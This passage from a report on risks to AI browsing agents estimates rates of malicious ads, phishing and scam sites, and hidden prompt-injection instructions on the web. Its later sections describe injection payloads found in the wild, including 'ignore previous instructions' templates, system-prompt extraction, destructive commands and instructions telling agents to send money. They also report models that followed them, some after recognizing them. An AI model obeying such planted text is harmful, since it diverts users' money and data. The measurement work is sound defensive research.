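A newspaper that sells its ad space automatically usually doesn't know which ads its visitors will see. As a page loads, the newspaper offers each empty slot through a supply-side platform, a company that auctions space for publishers. Advertisers bid through demand-side platforms, which buy space for them. The winner may be another ad network, which can auction the slot again. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) found slots that went through up to 15 auctions before showing a harmless ad, and up to 30 before showing a malicious one. In the longest chains, the last few auctions typically involved only networks that the team had caught serving malicious ads. A publisher that deals only with a careful network can therefore still show an ad from a careless network later in the chain.

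Attackers get past the review of new ads by cloaking. When reviewers and scanners follow the ad, they see a harmless page, such as a café's website, while the intended victims see a fake news interview about an investment or a prompt to install malware. Attackers can buy cloaking software ready-made. Once one platform accepts the ad, its partners tend to trust the ad too.

### A crawl from 2014

Zarras and colleagues carried out the first large academic count. For three months, their crawler visited each site on its list once a day and refreshed the page five times, collecting 673,596 unique ads. The team checked these ads with three kinds of detector. One ran each ad's code in an emulated browser and looked for attacks. Another compared the domains serving the ads with 49 blacklists, and flagged a domain only if it appeared on more than five. For ads that pushed visitors to download software,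 the third sent the files to VirusTotal, which scans them with dozens of antivirus programs. Together, the detectors flagged 6,601 incidents, or about 1% of the ads.

Part of the crawl list came from an antivirus company's record of pages that had behaved maliciously in the past, which could have inflated the result, though probably not by much. Sites outside the top and bottom 10,000 of the popularity ranking, which presumably included most of those pages, accounted for 11.8% of all ads and 11.5% of the malicious ones. The top 10,000 sites accounted for 76.6% of all ads and 82.3% of the malicious ones, so ads on those sites were no less likely to be malicious than ads elsewhere.

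The 1% counts each unique ad once, so it does not measure how often malicious ads appear. It also relies heavily on blacklists, which flagged 4,794 of the 6,601 incidents and can miss many scams. *ReDence* (2026), a study of a system for detecting scam websites, tested current browser protections and anti-scam tools on the sites its system had detected. It found that 61.2% of the sites that stole login details were flagged by at least one tool, but only 17.4% of the other scams were. The web has also changed a lot since 2014, when many attackers exploited browser plugins, such as Flash, that are now obsolete.

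### A trillion ads in 2025

Confiant's software checks ads as they load for real visitors on tens of thousands of "premium" websites and apps. In a sample of more than a trillion ad impressions in 2025, the company calculated that 0.32% were security violations, up from 0.21% in 2024. This category covers malware, phishing, scams, fake software updates and forced redirects.

Confiant's headline figure is higher, at one impression in 133, because it also counts the 0.43% of impressions with quality violations. Many of these ads slow down the page or play sound without permission, which hardly matters to an agent. Others make misleading claims, such as get-rich-quick offers and fake celebrity endorsements, which could matter a lot. The security category also includes "high risk business partners", whose ads may not harm anyone. The 0.32% is therefore only a rough estimate of the share of impressions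 that could hurt a user.

The half-year edition, Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2025), covers 550 billion impressions from January to June and gives the same security rate of 0.32%. Its quality rate is 0.96%, more than twice the annual figure, which brings the combined rate to one in 78 impressions. The quality rate is higher mostly because the annual edition counts only quality problems that led to a "confirmed intervention".

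The security figures have small inconsistencies too. Confiant added new threat categories in the annual edition but still calls its security rates directly comparable with earlier ones. It also says risk rose every quarter, but in its half-year edition the security rate fell from 0.33% in the first quarter to 0.31% in the second. The estimate is still close to 0.3%, but these problems are a reason to ignore differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

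The differences between ad platforms are much larger. Among 13 supply-side platforms in the first half of 2025, the lowest rate of malicious ads was 0.005%, or one ad in 20,000. The highest was Google's, at 1.46%, or one in 68. Google's rate was up from 0.88% in the previous half-year, a rise Confiant links to a hijacked campaign that promoted fake Google Ads and Google Authenticator sites. One platform reached 7.39% on its worst day, 23 times the overall average.

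Rates by browser ranged from 0.25% for Chrome to 1.37% for Firefox. Confiant attributes these differences partly to how well each environment filters ads and partly to who uses each browser. An agent running in Chrome won't necessarily encounter malicious ads at the same rate as a person using it, since attackers may target the two differently.

Confiant has a commercial interest in making malvertising look common, but its figure isn't clearly too high for the web as a whole. The sample leaves out small and disreputable sites, which may use worse ad networks. But Confiant's software also blocks ads, so some of the violations it counted probably never reached a visitor. The 0.32% is best read as the rate at which malicious ads arrive at a fairly reputable site before the site's last filter.

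The closest independent evidence is a crawl of news sites by Papadogiannakis and colleagues, in which about 5% of ad links led to problematic advertorials. That category is much broader than malicious ads, since it includes pages selling dubious health products that buyers may actually receive. The crawl also supports Confiant's finding that location matters, since it encountered 2.5 times as many distinct advertorial domains from the US as from the EU.

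### Scam ads on social media

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to disclose the ads it shows in the EU and UK. Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (*The Scam Ad Machine*, 2026) used these records to collect 14.57 million ads with English text over 23 days. They reported that 30.99% of the ads led to scams, phishing or malware. But these ads accounted for only 2.8% of impressions (304 million of 10.76 billion).

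The lower figure, 2.8%, is the better measure of exposure because the average scam ad appeared only 67 times, compared with about 1,040 times for other ads. Scammers upload huge numbers of near-identical ads, and ten advertisers placed 56% of the scam ads in the sample. The lower figure is still almost nine times Confiant's rate for websites, although the two teams used different definitions. Corrons and colleagues work for Gen, which sells Norton security software, so they also have an interest in the result.

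Other counts of Meta's scam ads don't include a total for all ads, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Austria's media regulator, KommAustria, identified 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads in three months, which had more than a billion impressions across the EU. About 71% of those ads were for online gambling. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that millions of scam ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU.

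Meta's internal estimates are higher. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* describes a December 2024 document in which the company estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. That is about four a day for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps daily.

Reuters also found that Meta had projected earning 10% of its 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta later called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", according to the British consumer organisation Which? (2025). Campaign's *Adland faces calls to tackle scam ads* reports a lower figure from Meta, perhaps 3–4% of revenue. Neither percentage converts directly into a share of impressions, partly because Meta charged some suspected scammers more for their ads.

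The Independent's *95 billion scam adverts shown to Britons on social media last year* reports another estimate, that about one in ten ads shown to British social media users is a scam. Juniper Research produced it for the banking app Revolut, which has an interest in showing that fraud starts on social media. These sources are consistent with a range of 3–10% for social feeds, but the 2.8% figure has the clearest method.

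Platforms' enforcement figures are even harder to use. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 8.3 billion ads that the company blocked or removed, over 99% of them before anyone saw them, so people saw up to 83 million. MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026) relays a complaint from VAB, a trade body for television advertising, that Google doesn't report how long scam ads ran or how many people saw them. Without those numbers, we can't calculate a rate.

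Meta's equivalent figure is even weaker. Norton's *Meta scam ads* reports that Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but many people may have seen an ad before the first report.

### From ads to pages

To convert a rate per ad into a rate per page, let p be the rate per ad and n the number of ads. If each ad is independent of the others, then:

**chance of at least one malicious ad = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

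With p = 0.32% and five ads on a page, the chance of at least one malicious ad is 1 − 0.9968⁵, or about 1.6%. Over 20 such pages, the agent receives 100 ads and the chance rises to about 27%. The table shows the same calculation for Confiant's other security rates from the first half of 2025.

| Rate used | Per ad | Page with 5 ads | 20 such pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest ad platform | 0.005% | 0.025% | 0.5% |
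| Chrome | 0.25% | 1.2% | 22% |
| Overall average | 0.32% | 1.6% | 27% |
| Firefox | 1.37% | 6.7% | 75% |
| Google's ad platform | 1.46% | 7.1% | 77% |
| Worst platform on its worst day | 7.39% | 32% | Over 99.9% |

The assumption of five ads per page affects the result considerably. With two ads per page, the average over 20 pages falls to 12%, and with ten it rises to 47%. A shopping site that carries no outside ads adds nothing to the total.

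These rates are far higher than the rate in the invented log at the beginning of the report, which had two malicious ads among 100,000. At Confiant's average, the log would have had about 320.

However, ads aren't independent of one another. The same few platforms may fill every slot on a page, and a site that uses a badly filtered platform will probably use it on the next page too. Malicious campaigns also come in bursts and target particular countries and browsers. None of the national markets that Confiant tracked had a security rate above 0.50% in 2024, but three did in 2025. On social media, the visitor's history also matters. Which? notes from the leaked documents that Meta's system shows people ads that match their interests, so clicking on one scam ad can bring more. An agent that works in its user's logged-in account could inherit that history or add to it.

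Clustering of this kind can greatly lower the share of sessions affected. Suppose malicious ads appear only in one-tenth of sessions, where they make up 3.2% of ads. An agent that sees 100 ads in one of those sessions has a 96% chance of meeting at least one malicious ad, but only about 10% of all sessions contain any. The average is still 0.32 malicious ads per session, and users in that tenth of sessions meet about three each. The 27% figure is close to the maximum, because with that average, no more than 32% of sessions can contain a malicious ad.

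### Most malicious ads need a click

A malicious ad usually affects the user only if the agent clicks on it, and the agent may not even see it. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested web agents on a copy of a news site with added banners, animations, carousels and videos. The agents never scrolled more than two screens down the page. They ignored banners that relied only on visual appeal, and clicked on banners only when the page's code contained a labelled button or hidden text that described the ad.

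Ads that get in the way of the task may be harder for an agent to ignore. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents without good ways of recognising ads clicked deceptive pop-ups 86% of the time. Those pop-ups were built to fool agents, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary banners.

If an agent clicked on one in every 1,000 malicious ads it received, it would open a malicious page in about one of every 3,100 sessions with 100 ads each. That click rate is only illustrative. The real rate would depend on the task, since an agent looking for a cheap television has good reason to click on an ad for one. Sponsored search results are especially likely to get such clicks and can lead to scam shops, but Confiant's rate covers websites and apps and doesn't measure how often sponsored results lead to these shops.

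*Forced redirects* send the browser to another page without a click. Most ads load inside an iframe, a separate document embedded in the page. Browser rules stop the ad's code from reading or changing the surrounding page, but Zarras and colleagues explain that the code could still send the whole tab to another address. Publishers can block this with a setting called a sandbox, which none of the sites in the 2014 crawl used. Attackers have since found other ways to redirect the tab, and Confiant describes a group called ScamClub that exploited browser flaws. If a redirect happens while an agent is reading a product review, its next screenshot might show a fake virus warning or prize offer, and the agent has to work out that this isn't part of its task.

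Confiant lists forced redirects among the top threats of 2025 but doesn't publish their share of the 0.32%. Its summary page, *MAQ Index 2026* (2026), mentions a campaign that used stolen Adobe and Google ads to hijack 59 million sessions. The full index links to an article about the same group, but the article's title describes "disrupting" 59 million malicious impressions, so Confiant may have stopped many of the redirects. If all 59 million were among the trillion impressions in the sample, this group alone accounted for about one ad in 17,000. An agent that loads 100 ads per session would then receive one of the group's ads in about 0.6% of sessions.

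After a redirect, the user usually loses nothing unless the agent enters card details, installs something or persuades the user to call a fake support line. In a common trick called ClickFix, a fake human-verification test tells the visitor to paste a command into the computer's terminal. An agent can follow that instruction only if it controls the whole computer rather than just a browser.

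## How often does browsing lead to phishing and scam sites?

*Predicting Impending Exposure to Malicious Content from User Behavior* (Sharif, Urakawa and colleagues, 2018) uses the most detailed log with a rate per session. It reports one browsing session with a phishing or malware page for every 1,733 harmless sessions, or very roughly one in 17,000 website visits. The log covers Japanese smartphone users in 2017 and leaves out encrypted traffic, so it is a weak guide to what an AI agent meets today. Other evidence would support rates well below or far above this one.

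### Why crawls miss these sites

Sharif and colleagues point out that popular sites seldom link to malicious ones, so a crawl that starts from popular sites and follows links may never reach phishing and scam sites. These sites also often disappear quickly. *ReDence* collected scam sites that people had reported to the US Better Business Bureau in the summer of 2026, and 366 of them went offline during the study. About two-thirds of those were phishing for login details. The same kind of crawl works fairly well for dark patterns, because shops keep their checkout pages online and want people to find them.

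A crawler that reaches a scam site may still miss the scam. Five sites in the *ReDence* tests imitated government agencies but showed harmless information to visitors from the wrong location. Nine fake employers asked for money only after moving applicants to WhatsApp or Telegram, and seven investment scams showed their deposit demands only to visitors who had registered an account. Some phishing pages sit behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that this tactic became more common again in the third quarter of 2026.

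Many victims reach phishing sites through messages, which a crawler doesn't receive. According to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, phishing by text message rose 40% in a single quarter. An agent that manages its user's inbox will encounter such links, while the exposure of an agent that only shops will depend mostly on search results and ads.

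*ReDence* looked for scams among new sites by monitoring a public log of newly issued website security certificates from October 1 to 28, 2026. The log yielded 21.7 million domains, of which 552,809 had working websites. An AI system investigated each working site and flagged 4,054. Researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 4,042 were scams, which is 0.73% of the working sites, or one in 137.

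The system missed few scams. In a random sample of 2,000 sites that it had passed as harmless, the researchers found one scam. This suggests it missed about 270 in total, though with only one miss in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than 10 to about 1,500. Scams therefore make up between 0.7% and 1% of these new sites. But this figure counts sites rather than visits, and many brand-new sites have hardly any visitors.

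### Counts of phishing sites

APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, up 10% from the first. June had 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023. APWG counts each reported phishing site as one attack, even if criminals advertise it through thousands of different links. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* gives a similar total of 1,028,332 attacks for February to April.

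*Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (2019) reports that Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, contained 573,433 phishing sites in one week of September 2017, of which 24,756 were new that week. The total includes sites added in earlier weeks, so it is not comparable with a quarterly total of new attacks.

None of these counts measures visits. APWG's roughly 1.1 million phishing sites would have received about 11 million visits in the quarter if each attracted 10, or over a billion if each attracted 1,000. The counts also depend on who reports. APWG says some email systems stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it because the systems treat the forwarded messages as harmful.

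Data from the domain name system (DNS), which browsers use to look up a site's address, comes closer to measuring visits. Quad9, a nonprofit DNS provider, reports in *Trends H1 2025* that it blocked 6.9 billion lookups for five malicious advertising domains in six months. This can't be turned into a rate without the total number of lookups. Even then, it wouldn't be a rate of visits, because these campaigns hijack browser settings and an affected device may contact the same domain repeatedly.

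### Logs of what people opened

Sharif and colleagues obtained logs of both malicious and harmless visits by 20,645 consenting customers of KDDI, a large Japanese mobile provider, from April 1 to June 30, 2017. They compared every address with daily copies of Google's Safe Browsing list. Over the three months, 2,172 people (11%) opened at least one listed page, and 2,019 of them opened a page that Google had classified as phishing.

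The "phishing" label was broad, so the 11% covers more than fake login pages. The researchers looked up 25 of the "phishing" domains in other security lists and found that 20 were also listed as malware. One led to a fake antivirus download.

To calculate the rate per session, the paper defines a session as a run of page requests with no gap longer than 20 minutes. A session counted as exposed if it included a page that was on Google's list or was added within two days. Harmless sessions in the test periods averaged about 52 requests. The paper equates ten requests with two website visits, so a session is about ten visits, which gives the estimate of one exposed session per 17,000 visits.

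The log includes only unencrypted web pages loaded over the mobile network, so it leaves out Wi-Fi and all encrypted connections. Leaving out encrypted traffic mattered less in 2017, when the researchers could cite evidence that most malicious traffic was unencrypted. Every scam site in the *ReDence* sample came from a log of certificates for encrypted connections, so a study like this one would now probably miss most visits to such sites.

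People also opened some pages up to 87 days before Google listed them, and visits peaked two days before listing. A page might have been harmless for some of that time, so the researchers chose the two-day limit.

Their results depend heavily on this choice. They trained a model to predict whether a session would lead to a malicious page, and at one setting it raised an alarm in 3% of the sessions they had counted as harmless. After allowing for pages that were flagged later, they estimated that only about 1% were false alarms. This implies roughly 2% of sessions included a page that was eventually flagged, about 35 times the rate under the two-day limit. Some of those pages were surely harmless when people opened them, so 2% is best treated as an upper estimate.

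The risk was also very uneven. Between half and two-thirds of the exposed users had all their malicious visits in one session. Exposed users browsed more than the others, and spent a larger share of their browsing on adult, advertising and video-search pages and a smaller share on education, finance and news. *On the effectiveness of risk prediction based on users browsing behavior*, an earlier study that used antivirus data from more than 100,000 people, also describes some users who never meet a malicious page and others who seem to meet one daily. An agent that buys printer paper should resemble the first group, while one that looks for a free football stream will be closer to the second.

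More recent figures come from Netskope, a security company that sells web filtering to employers. Among its customers' staff, 87 of every 10,000 people clicked on a phishing link each month between October 2024 and October 2025. According to Electronics Media, the links came from channels including email, messaging apps, social media, ads and search results.

Netskope's trend is hard to interpret. In its 2026 report, Netskope says the rate fell by 27% from 119 per 10,000 the year before, to about 87. But it had earlier reported a 2024 rate of just over 80, which would mean almost no change. Rates also vary by country. Bushell-Embling (2025), in *Phishing attacks on Australian workers growing more successful*, reports a Netskope figure of 120 per 10,000 for Australia.

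If users in the Japanese study had the same chance of exposure each month, independent of other months, the 11% figure would mean just under 4% were exposed per month, about four times Netskope's rate. The Japanese users were on their own phones, while Netskope's were at work, often behind company filters. The two studies also measure different things. Netskope counts people who clicked on phishing links, so its rate depends partly on how cautious they were. An agent might be more or less cautious.

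### Search results

Search engines are probably the most important route to scams for an agent sent to find a product or service. *LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) measured the share of a search query's results that lead to scam sites. On Bing, "Double my bitcoin quickly" returned 6 scam sites in 20 results, and even "Safe ways to buy bitcoins" returned 2.

An agent that opened three of those results at random would have a 68% chance of opening at least one scam site with the first query and a 28% chance with the second. Most agents probably favor the top results or names they recognize, which could lower the risk a lot. But agents often write their own queries, so a careless request can turn into a dangerous search without the user seeing the wording.

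The two bitcoin queries are weak evidence about ordinary searches, because cryptocurrency attracts a lot of fraud and Paudel and Stringhini built their system to find queries that return as many scams as possible. Starting from 1,663 known scam sites, they collected about 1.5 million suggested search terms and trained a model to pick the ones most likely to return scams. Searching those terms turned up 52,493 scam sites that nobody had reported. An automated classifier judged which sites were scams, so the total will include some mistakes. Even so, it shows that search engines index many scam sites, including many missing from ordinary blocklists and victim reports.

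Paid listings can put a scam above all the ordinary search results, as with the fake ALDI shop that Wu and colleagues documented. The ad's landing page redirected to another domain, so anyone who checked only the address in the ad would have missed the shop.

Evidence that the shop was fake was also easy to find. According to Google's AI-generated overview, ALDI does not currently sell a television on wheels, and the real supermarket uses a different domain. An agent that checked either fact before paying could have avoided the scam. But this is a single case, so we can't use it to estimate what share of sponsored listings lead to fake shops.

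### How much blocklists catch

Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing to warn people before they open a listed site. In the Japanese logs, visits to deceptive pages dropped sharply once Google listed them, but visits to malware pages did not. An agent benefits only if its browser checks such a list and the agent, or the software running it, respects the warning.

*ReDence* measured how many scams the lists miss by opening each of its 4,042 sites in Chrome, with Chrome's strongest protection setting on, as soon as it detected the site. It also checked the sites with three other tools and kept checking for a week.

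| Protection | Flagged at detection | Flagged within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The four companies together flagged only 27.5% of the sites at detection. The seven-day figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported every site to all four companies. Google confirmed that these reports helped it identify 83 of the sites.

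Safe Browsing's coverage depended heavily on the type of scam. It initially flagged 44.1% of the sites that stole login details but only 7.9% of the rest. For sites imitating banks and card companies, the share flagged rose from 44.1% at first to 69.8% within a week. For fake rental listings, it rose from 5.4% to 21.5%. This is a problem for shopping agents because *ScamWorld* found that agents go through with payment scams far more often than with those that ask for credentials.

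The study gives every scam site equal weight, whether it had one visitor or 100,000, so the share of sites on the Safe Browsing list (16%) may differ greatly from the share of visits the list stops. The list would stop 80% of attempted visits if the listed sites attracted that many, perhaps because widely advertised scams get reported sooner, but almost none if hardly anyone visited the listed sites.

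Timing may also widen the apparent gap. The researchers found many sites soon after their certificates appeared, perhaps before the operators began sending people to them. Within a week, Safe Browsing's coverage had doubled and 41.3% of the sites were unavailable. The mix of scams also lowered average coverage, since 77% of the sites in the sample did not steal login details. If half had, initial coverage would have been 26%.

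Other factors work in the opposite direction. The sample can't include scams that the detection system missed, and a site that evades one automated detector may well evade Google's. A delay also matters more for a site that lasts only a few days. For the bank imitations that Safe Browsing added during the week, the median delay was about 30 hours, which could be long enough for a phishing campaign to reach most of its victims.

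### A rough range for agents

No log of AI agents' browsing shows how often they reach phishing and scam sites, so any estimate has to be based on data about human browsing. The table below assumes four website visits per task. For Netskope's figure, it also assumes that each month a worker visits 1,000 websites and clicks on no more than one phishing link.

| Basis | Per website visit | Per 1,000 tasks |
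|---|---|---|
| Netskope, workplace clicks, 2024–25 | 1 in 115,000 | 0.03 |
| Sharif and colleagues, pages listed within two days | 1 in 17,000 | 0.2 |
| Sharif and colleagues, including pages flagged later | 1 in 500 | 8 |

For ordinary shopping and research, a plausible rate is between 0.03 and 8 encounters per 1,000 tasks. The highest estimate is more than 200 times the lowest, and neither is a firm limit. The middle row has the clearest definition, but it misses encrypted sites, so the current rate could easily be higher. The user's request can matter more than any of these averages. An agent that reorders groceries from a known supermarket may almost never meet a scam site, while one that searches for ways to double its user's bitcoin quickly could find several on the first page of results.

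## How common are hidden instructions aimed at AI systems?

Khodayari and colleagues found that about 8 in every million web pages contained instructions aimed at AI systems in October 2025. Malicious ads are roughly 2,000 times more common, assuming five ads per page and Confiant's average rate. Most of the instructions were pranks or attempts to annoy scrapers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. They found instructions to take data or run destructive commands on no more than about one page in 8 million. The researchers searched only public pages for known English phrases, so their counts are minimums.

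### From 12,075 instructions to a rate

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 instructions in Common Crawl. The instructions were on 8.1 pages per million (one in 124,000) and 11.5 hosts per million (one in 87,000).

The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning numerical internet addresses. These searches added 2,046 pages and raised the number of affected hosts from 285 to 2,042. But the team retrieved only pages that matched its phrases, so without a count of clean pages, these results can't show how common affected pages are. Combining these hosts with the Common Crawl count would also give heavy weight to one unusual template, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, which appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the combined total. At least 733 of those hosts must have come from Censys or Shodan, since Common Crawl had only 285 affected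 hosts.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl. Contributors such as employers posting job ads wrote 18%, and people leaving comments or forum posts wrote 2%, on 127 pages. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Job boards, shops, web hosts and phone companies had higher rates even among fairly popular sites, while banks and travel sites had lower ones. An agent that applies for jobs therefore probably meets hidden instructions at a higher rate than the average of 8 per million, and one that checks a bank balance at a lower rate.

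### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instructions from all three sources by purpose. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
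| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The first group consists mostly of instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. It also includes 157 destructive commands on 141 pages, such as commands to delete every file on a computer or every table in a database. An agent that controls only a browser has no terminal to run them in.

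Of the 13 instructions meant to obtain data, nine target the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and four target secrets such as access keys. One combines a request for a copy of the AI system's prompt data with a request for a limerick about cheese, so even these instructions are not all serious.

The data-seeking instructions and the commands appear on at most 151 pages. If all of them had come from Common Crawl, the rate would be one page in 8 million. An agent that loads 20 random pages per task would then meet such a page about once every 400,000 tasks, compared with once every 6,200 tasks for instructions of any kind.

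Some of the milder instructions could still hurt a user. An instruction to recommend a product might change what a shopping agent buys, though promotional text of all kinds appeared on at most one page per million. One host had 359 pages with instructions for AI systems to send the user to a different website. Bot traps are a problem for agents that fill in forms. For example, one job ad includes an instruction for any AI system writing an application to begin with "I AM A BOT", and the user could miss out on the job if an agent complied.

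### Hidden from people, but not always from agents

About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display. These include comments in the page's code, data meant for search engines, and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends ahead of the page). The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, so the team loaded those pages in a browser. A visitor could have seen only 236 of these instructions (5%). Another 2,703 (59%) were invisible, often because the text matched the background colour or another element covered it. Most of the rest were no longer there.

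Whether an agent receives hidden text depends on the software that prepares the page for the model. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) planted six instructions on a fake council page about bin collections. Software that extracts a page's text passed on four, including white text on a white background and a block that browsers don't display. It dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image description. This is one small test, but it shows that text extraction can make hidden instructions look like ordinary text.

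Operators put 45% of the instructions found in Common Crawl in HTTP headers. An agent that receives only the page or a screenshot never reads these headers, so nearly half of the instructions behind the headline rate pose no risk to it. An agent that fetches pages with programming tools may receive the headers too.

### Old instructions and common templates

Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. The researchers checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already had an instruction. The share was 77% for copies from six months earlier and 66% for copies from a year earlier.

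These figures overstate how long a typical instruction lasts, because the sample includes only pages that still had one in October 2025 and misses any that owners had already deleted.

The wording is also repetitive. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and the most common one, an order to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. A filter with a short list of rules could catch most of this collection. But the collection came from a search for set phrases, which favours repeated wording. The same problem affects the finding that 99% of the instructions tell the AI to abandon its task, since many of the search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions".

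### What models did with 100 real instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey this kind of text. They picked 100 distinct instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers checked each response by hand and found that models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

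| Page format | Followed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models probably obeyed most often with plain text because removing the code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. HTML and raw responses had high failure rates because many of these pages were too long for some models. Leaving out the failed runs raises the compliance rates only slightly, to 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so failures don't explain most of the gap with plain text. Some of the failed runs might still have ended in compliance, since small models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most likely to obey.

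Small models followed 4.2% of the instructions overall and 8.0% in plain text. The overall rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for closed-source ones. The closed-source group included only two models, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Together they complied in 5 of 800 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.5%. They pointed out the injection in 25% of their runs, more often than any other group. However, in six runs across the whole experiment, a model recognized the instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

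The 1.6% compliance rate is an average over distinct instructions, counting each once regardless of how many pages it appears on. An agent on the real web would encounter the common templates far more often than the rare ones. If models follow the instruction to return random numbers less often than average, the compliance rate per encounter would be lower than 1.6%.

Summarizing a page is also very different from acting on it. The models had no tools, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary. To make an unwanted purchase, an agent has to drop its user's task, open the payment page, fill in the details and confirm, and it may refuse or ask the user at any of these steps. But an agent that reads many pages during a long task has more chances to go wrong, and its mistakes can cost money. The results are good evidence that strong models usually ignore crude instructions when summarizing,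 but we can infer little from them about how often an agent with a stored credit card would pay.

### Instructions that ask for money

Google scanned several monthly versions of Common Crawl and found a similar mixture. Many instructions were pranks, self-promotion or requests to add something useful to a summary. Others tried to drive AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few attempts to steal data and little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. It also found commands to delete a user's files but considered them unlikely to work.

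Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious instructions in these scans rose by 32%. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise is hard to interpret. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300 independent cases. The cases may also not be independent, since many could come from one operator.

More worrying examples appear in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes 12 cases from the company's own monitoring. One page was designed to make agents buy running shoes, and another to make them sign the user up for a paid plan. In a third case, two related sites carried instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal.

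The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up comments. It contained 24 injection attempts designed to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. If any of them worked, the ad could reach people and agents who never see the hidden text. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a real ad-checking system.

We can't combine these cases with the crawl's rates, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it checked and its monitoring evidently picks up a different set of pages. Destroying data accounts for 14.2% of the intents Unit 42 recorded, while destructive commands make up only 1% of the instructions in the academic study. The two collections also differ in how visible the instructions are. Plainly visible text accounts for 38% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data.

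In April 2026, another security company, Forcepoint, published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a set of examples from live sites. One page forbids AI systems from answering questions about it and tells them to write a poem about corn instead. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a more serious example from the same research, which gave agents step-by-step instructions for a PayPal payment. Forcepoint thought that templates shared across several domains were a sign of organized tooling, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

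Three months later, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns that were closer to ordinary online fraud. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, explains that the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank, with hidden text telling agents to treat it as the real site. When Zscaler tested 26 models, 4 paid for the key.

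There is no evidence that the payment scam tricked any real agents. According to SC Media, the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested. Adding two sites would not visibly change a rate based on 24.8 million hosts. But many of the agents that look for those services could still encounter the sites because they rank high in search results.

### Scans from autumn 2026

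A more recent scan of Common Crawl covers only HTTP headers. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, checked 217 million responses from September 2026, a tenth of that month's archive. Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, but most of these only pointed agents to another file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

Andrews doesn't give the total number of sites in the sample, so we can't calculate a rate per site. The earlier crawl had at most 179 hosts with header injections in 1.2 billion pages, or 0.15 hosts per million pages, compared with 0.14 in the new scan. This comparison is rough because the number of hosts doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pages and the two searches used different methods, but it shows no sign of a surge in header injections over the year.

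Andrews's employer, the security company Signals Corps, also checked llms.txt files, which site owners write for AI systems. Andrews reports that 2 of 113,457 sites had injection attempts in these files, or about 18 per million. With only two cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 64 per million, a range that includes the 11.5 hosts per million from the 2025 crawl.

### What the searches miss

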